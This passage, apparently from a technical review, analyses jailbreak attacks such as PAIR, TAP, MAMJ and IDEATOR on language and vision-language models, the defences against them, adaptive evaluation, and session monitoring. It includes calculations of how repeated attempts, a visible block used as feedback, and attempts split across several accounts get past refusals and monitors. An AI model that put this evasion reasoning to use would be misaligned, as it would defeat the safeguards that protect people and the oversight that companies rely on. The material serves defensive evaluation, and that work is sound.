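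$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{jail}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and $A_{\text{jail}}$ is its accuracy on the questions it answered under attack. Refusals don't count as wrong answers, so an attack can have a low success rate and no tax.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. PAIR reduced that accuracy by as much as 91% in relative terms, to about 8%. On the hardest competition problems, where the original accuracy was 44.5%, the relative loss was above 80% with PAIR and above 40% with TAP. An attack that told the model to ignore the instruction to refuse caused no loss, so the refusal instruction hadn't damaged the model's mathematics. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP both got answers more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26% across the attacks tested.

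PAIR's good score in one study does not contradict its heavy losses in the other. StrongREJECT gives high scores to replies that are specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. It accepted 95.5% of the deliberately false replies that Wu and colleagues collected. The tasks also differ. An open-ended request can keep its meaning through a good deal of rewording, but changing one number in a mathematics problem changes the answer, so a target that correctly solves the altered problem will be marked wrong.

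Nikolić and colleagues anticipated this and ran a second version of PAIR that instructed the attacker to change only the context around the question. They gave TAP's attacker a similar instruction, but TAP still showed a large jailbreak tax on the hardest problems. Either the attacker followed the instruction and the surrounding text alone disrupted the target's reasoning, or it changed the question and part of the tax is intent drift.

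They found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and its tax. Tan and colleagues' results also show that attacks with different success rates can produce replies of similar quality. On MaliciousInstruct, TAP's success rate on the open models was about eight points above PAIR's, but their average StrongREJECT scores, which rate the content of the replies, were almost identical (0.794 and 0.796).

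The tax may be shrinking for some attacks. In the 2026 tests by Zhu and colleagues, the average loss fell from 33.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% on Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. The weaker models often failed to decode ciphers that the stronger ones could read. Zhu and colleagues also kept the best result from ten ways of asking for each answer, which lowers the measured tax. Nikolić and colleagues, by contrast, found that the tax stayed about as high on Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

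None of the 28 jailbreaks tested used a refinement loop, so the results may not carry over to PAIR and TAP. A more capable target should cope better with a distracting story around a question. But if the attacker has removed a number from the question, the target can't recover it and will only answer the altered question better.

These tests of usefulness all used text alone, and Souly and colleagues say it is unclear whether their benchmark suits models that also take images. A test for vision-language models could show the target a picture of an arithmetic problem and compare its accuracy with and without an attack. Both conditions would need the same picture, because a target that misreads a digit can get the answer wrong even without an attack.

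## Defences tested against refined prompts

Most of the success rates so far come from models with no protection beyond their own training. A company that offers a model to the public can add defences at several points:

| Defence | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The model's weights | Makes refusals of harmful requests more likely |
| Robust image encoder | Between the image and the language model | Reduces the effect of small pixel changes |
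| Added safety instructions | The text the model receives | Warn the model about harm, or rewrite the prompt |
| Guard model | The prompt or the reply | Blocks whatever it classifies as harmful |
| Session or account monitoring | A series of requests | Looks for signs of an attack across attempts |

Training, encoders, instructions and guard models usually deal with one request at a time, so each round of a refinement loop gives the attacker another chance to get past them. Monitoring is more likely to detect the attack the more rounds it takes.

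### Safety training on refined prompts

Developers can pair the successful jailbreak prompts from a refinement loop with the replies the model should have given, and train on the pairs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, that write jailbreak prompts for training and testing.

A model trained on one attacker's prompts may learn to recognise patterns in those prompts without learning to refuse the underlying requests. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that had produced no training data. It also tested Astra against multi-turn attackers that read its replies and change strategy, and kept these out of training too. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts, so the reported pass rate is one minus the best-of-$n$ attack success rate. OpenAI says Astra refused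 most of the fixed prompts and did better than earlier models in the multi-turn tests.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts. According to the system card, attacker models wrote the fixed test prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on them.

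A refusal rate of 91.5% also offers less protection against a persistent attacker than it seems to. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.915^{20} \approx 0.83$$

The true figure is probably lower, because the failures may be concentrated in a few requests.

Developers need to check refined prompts before training on them. In the bakery example, one rewrite asked only how a baker works out the day's takings. If a developer labelled that prompt as an attack, the model would learn to refuse a harmless question. False positives from the judge cause a similar problem by adding failed attacks to the collection of successful ones. Developers can reduce the damage by removing prompts that have lost the original intent and adding harmless prompts in the same style, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse the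 style itself.

### A more robust image encoder

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, retrained CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA, to resist tuned pixels. They altered the pixels of ordinary photographs to mislead the encoder, then trained it to give the altered and original versions similar vectors. The basic training objective is

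$$L = -\frac{R_p \cdot R_c}{\lVert R_p \rVert\,\lVert R_c \rVert}$$

where $R_p$ is the vector for the altered image and $R_c$ is the vector for the original. $L$ is lowest when the two point in the same direction. The encoder could achieve that by giving every image the same vector, so the method holds one vector fixed while it adjusts the other. The new encoder, Sim-CLIP+, replaces the old one without any retraining of the language model.

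Sim-CLIP+ reduced the success rate of one pixel-level attack from 28.0% to 15.0% on one version of LLaVA and from 34.0% to 19.3% on another. The test used only 25 requests, and the attack images were tuned on a different model, MiniGPT-4, rather than against Sim-CLIP+. Tuned images rarely transfer between models, so some of the attack's successes without the defence may be requests that LLaVA would have answered anyway. The comparison doesn't include a test with an ordinary image, which would have shown how many.

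Sim-CLIP+ was less effective against HADES, which combines typed words, generated pictures and tuned pixels. It lowered attack success rates from 82–96% to 64–74%. This result is more relevant to a loop like IDEATOR, whose images rely on what they depict. The encoder's training is meant to preserve a picture's content, so it can't remove harm contained in that content.

The new encoder seems to do little harm to performance in ordinary use. Accuracy on questions about images rose on both models, from 57.3% to 60.3% and from 54.3% to 55.7%. Scores for image captions rose slightly on one model and fell by about 3% on the other.

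### Instructions and guard models against MAMJ

Cui and colleagues repeated their GPT-4o tests of MAMJ, the attacker with learned instructions and weights, with four defences. AdaShield adds a safety instruction to the input, and VLMGuard-R1 reasons about the prompt and rewrites it. The other two, Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard, are guard models, so an attack against them counted as a success only if the judge gave the reply a 4 or 5 and the guard model let it through.

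The table shows success rates over all of MM-SafetyBench, and over the eight scenarios with a plainly harmful phrase, calculated from the results for each scenario:

| Defence | IDEATOR, all 13 | MAMJ, all 13 | IDEATOR, harmful eight | MAMJ, harmful eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 82.0% | 73% | 88% |
| AdaShield | 48.0% | 52.7% | 54% | 53% |
| VLMGuard-R1 | 42.7% | 49.2% | 44% | 48% |
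| Llama Guard 4 | 41.1% | 54.2% | 53% | 57% |
| LlavaGuard | 49.6% | 64.2% | 64% | 70% |

Every defence reduced the success rate of both attacks, but MAMJ still succeeded on almost half of the requests against the most effective one. The success rate of VisCo, the other refinement attack, fell from 54.2% to between 34.7% and 44.2%.

MAMJ had the highest average success rate under every defence Cui and colleagues tested, but its lead over IDEATOR shrank from 20.2 points without a defence to between 4.7 and 14.5 with one. MAMJ lost between 18 and 33 points, depending on the defence, while IDEATOR lost between 12 and 21. With AdaShield, MAMJ lost 36% of its original successes and IDEATOR lost 22%. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that MAMJ stays relatively stable under the guard models while older attacks degrade.

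The most likely reason is that MAMJ did all its learning on GPT-4o without these defences, so some of what it learned no longer helped when they were on.

In the eight plainly harmful scenarios, MAMJ's lead disappeared with AdaShield and was only about four to six points with the other defences. The rest of its advantage came from questions about politics and professional advice. A lower success rate on those questions doesn't necessarily mean a better defence. With Llama Guard 4 screening the replies, IDEATOR's successes on health questions fell from 43 out of 109 to two. The guard model may have blocked dangerous advice or almost every answer about health, and the test included no harmless health questions to show which.

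Results for single scenarios are also noisy. IDEATOR succeeded on 29 of the 44 malware requests without a defence and on 34 with Llama Guard 4. A filter that only removes replies can't make more attacks succeed, so the increase probably reflects variation between runs.

LlavaGuard was the least effective of the four. Its developers built it to assess the safety of images, which may explain why it did poorly at checking replies.

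Cui and colleagues tested each defence separately, but companies can combine them. If AdaShield and Llama Guard 4 worked independently, MAMJ's success rate with both would be

$$82.0\% \times \frac{52.7}{82.0} \times \frac{54.2}{82.0} \approx 35\%$$

It would be higher if the prompts that get past one defence also tend to get past the other.

There is also some evidence from a deployed system that safety instructions help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the instructions used on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, compared with API access without them.

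### Filters applied after the search

Besides the perplexity filter described earlier, Tan and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on the same text-only attacks against Qwen2.5-7B, using it to screen either the prompts or the replies. They also tested an output filter built from Jev, the evaluator that guides their own attack, JSB.

| Attack | No filter | Llama Guard on prompts | Llama Guard on replies | Jev on replies |
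|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 57% | 32% | 24% | 3% |
| TAP | 76% | 33% | 23% | 4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 45% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| JSB | 86% | 47% | 28% | 1% |

Screening replies worked better than screening prompts against every attack except AutoDAN-Turbo, where the two were equal. A successful reply has to contain the content the attacker wanted, even if the prompt hides its purpose. Screening replies also brought the success rates of JSB, PAIR and TAP close together, with JSB ahead of PAIR by four requests out of 100.

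JSB's fall to 1% is largely due to the filter using the same judge as JSB's search. The filter blocks any reply with a Jev score of at least 0.5, and JSB stops searching when a reply reaches 0.7, so the filter was certain to block any reply that ended the search. The results for PAIR and TAP are better evidence for the filter, because those attacks used other judges during their searches.

The filter would be hard to use in a real service, though. Jev compares each reply with the original harmful request, which the researchers had but a service receiving only the rewritten prompt would not. It also gives a high score to any reply that attempts the request and includes specific details, as good answers to harmless questions do. A service would first need another way to decide whether the request was harmful, which is the difficult part. Tan and colleagues present the filter as an exploration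 and do not report how often it flags harmless replies.

More importantly, all these filters acted on the final prompts and replies after the search had ended, so the attacker could not react to a block. About one in three of JSB's successful replies got past Llama Guard. If the attacker could continue after a block, and each new successful reply had an independent one-in-three chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three such replies got through would be about 70%. The filter's decisions on one request are unlikely to be fully independent, but the example shows why 28% is not a limit on what JSB could achieve.

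### Adaptive evaluation

An adaptive evaluation lets the attacker adjust to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* used this approach to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and none proved robust.

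The successful attacks were checked by hand, so judging errors are unlikely to explain their success. An adaptive attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt. AdaShield also adds an instruction, so MAMJ's 52.7% success rate against it could be considerably higher if the attacker had trained with AdaShield switched on.

The tests described above gave attackers very different opportunities to adapt:

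| Test | What the attacker could do about the defence |
|---|---|
| Sim-CLIP+ against the pixel-level attack | Nothing, because the images came from another model |
| Filters on JSB, PAIR and TAP | Nothing, because the search had ended |
| Four defences against MAMJ | Change the second prompt after seeing the first result |
| OpenAI's multi-turn tests | Read replies and change strategy, but only against the model itself |
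| *The Attacker Moves Second* | Choose and tune an attack for each defence, with a large budget |

A low attack success rate near the top of the table is weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker. The same filter could do very well in one of these tests and fail in another.

*The Attacker Moves Second* tests whether an attacker with plenty of computing power can break a defence, but it doesn't measure how much effort this takes. A defence that fails after thousands of attempts can still be useful if the service detects the attack after twenty. The study also covers defences for language models, so its results don't show how image encoders or image filters would perform.

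### Monitoring a session or account

Suppose a monitor flags each attempt in a refinement loop with probability $f$, independently of the others. The chance that a search of $n$ attempts escapes every flag is

$$P(\text{no flag}) = (1-f)^n$$

A monitor with $f = 0.2$ misses four attempts out of five, but a 20-round search would go unflagged only about 1% of the time, because $0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$. False flags also accumulate. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests, about 2% of ordinary sessions with 20 requests will contain at least one.

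| Requests in the session | Attack escapes every flag | Ordinary session gets a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 11% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 2.0% |

These rates are assumptions chosen to show the effect, not measurements of a real monitor.

The top row describes an attacker like MAMJ, which learns in advance and sends only two prompts per request. It would usually escape such a monitor on a single request, but not if it made many requests from the same account.

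Attacks are rare, so even a small false-flag rate produces many more false alarms than real ones. In a million ordinary sessions and 100 attack sessions, each with 20 requests, a monitor that acts on a single flag would catch about 99 of the attacks. It would also flag about 19,800 ordinary sessions, so only about one flagged session in 200 would be an attack.

If the monitor waited for a second flag, it would catch about 93 attacks and 188 ordinary sessions, so about one in three of the sessions it caught would be an attack. The share of attacks that escape would rise from 1.2% to 6.9%, but false alarms would fall by a factor of about 100.

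All these figures hold only if flags are independent, which is doubtful for a refinement loop. The attacker builds each prompt on earlier ones, so if the monitor misses one version, it will probably miss the next. Suppose the monitor flags 40% of the prompts in half of all searches and none in the other half. The average is still 20%, but about half of the 20-round searches are never flagged, compared with 1% if flags were independent.

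False flags probably cluster too. A pharmacist who asks about dangerous drug doses all day may receive many, while most people never receive any. Clustering would mean that fewer sessions contain a false flag, but the same people would be flagged repeatedly, and waiting for a second flag would do little to protect them.

The monitor must also connect the attempts. In PAIR and IDEATOR, every prompt starts a new conversation, so a monitor that checks each conversation separately would see only one request at a time. Monitoring by account solves this unless the attacker uses several accounts. If the attacker split 20 attempts equally among ten accounts, a monitor that required two flags on one account would miss the whole search about 66% of the time.

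A refinement loop can use a visible block as feedback. A flag that only alerts the company avoids this, at least until the company restricts the account, but a flag raised after the reply doesn't stop the attacker from receiving it.

According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI has improved its safeguards' ability to use context from more than one conversation, and it treats accounts it considers higher-risk more conservatively. According to the system card, OpenAI trained Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also tested a safeguard that combines safety signals across conversations, using difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent may not be clear from any single message. Detecting a refinement loop is a different problem, so the results don't show how well the safeguard would catch one.

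### What developers report about images

OpenAI's card for Astra measures how often the model replies safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. OpenAI reports that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, except on hate, where it did worse but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The card doesn't describe these requests as jailbreaks, and its section on jailbreaks doesn't mention images, so it gives no success rate for refined image-text prompts.

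Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 has no section on jailbreaks through images either. It reports single-turn and multi-turn tests of harmful requests, and prompt injection tests with adaptive attackers. Its section on multimodal tasks covers capabilities, such as reading charts and using a computer. Its two sections on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, cover cyber capabilities and alignment.

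OpenAI's and Anthropic's general safety results aren't directly comparable. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without production safeguards, while Anthropic says its evaluations include safeguards unless it states otherwise. A lower jailbreak success rate in one company's results could reflect an additional filter rather than a model that refuses more reliably.

OpenAI describes a guard model for ChatGPT Images 2.0, its image-generation system. The model is trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, and it checks the text and images going in, then the finished picture before the user sees it. The text-only tests also screened both inputs and outputs, but this guard model protects image generation, not conversations about images.

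*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) independently evaluates seven models across language-only, vision-language and image-generation use, and its tests include established jailbreak attacks. These attacks are useful for comparing models, but they aren't tailored to each model's defences.

### The cost to ordinary users

A defence that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. The results for MAMJ and for the text-only filters include no harmless requests, so they don't measure how often these defences refuse legitimate ones. An evaluator could measure that refusal rate by sending each defence legitimate requests on the same subjects, with images where the attack uses them.

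Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that adding a blank picture was enough to make several models refuse many more harmless but borderline requests. A defence that makes a model even more cautious about images could therefore reduce attack success mainly by making it refuse more requests overall, including harmless ones.

Developers publish some evidence about this trade-off. OpenAI says Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its two predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest refusal rates on harmless requests of any recent model. Both companies took these measurements themselves, and neither statement is specifically about images.

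Companies can also interfere less with legitimate work by blocking fewer requests. Claude Opus 5 has the same cyber safeguards as an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, except that Anthropic now lets all users search source code for security flaws, to support defensive work. Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers use more often. For chemical and biological risks, it limits who can be exempted from its real-time classifiers, so that some legitimate users can do work the classifiers would otherwise block.

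Mistakes in account monitoring can affect users for longer than mistakes by a guard model, which cost the user one answer and leave them free to rephrase the question. A user whose account is wrongly marked as high-risk may face more refusals in later conversations without knowing why. A company can limit this harm by letting flags expire and having a person review an account before restricting it.
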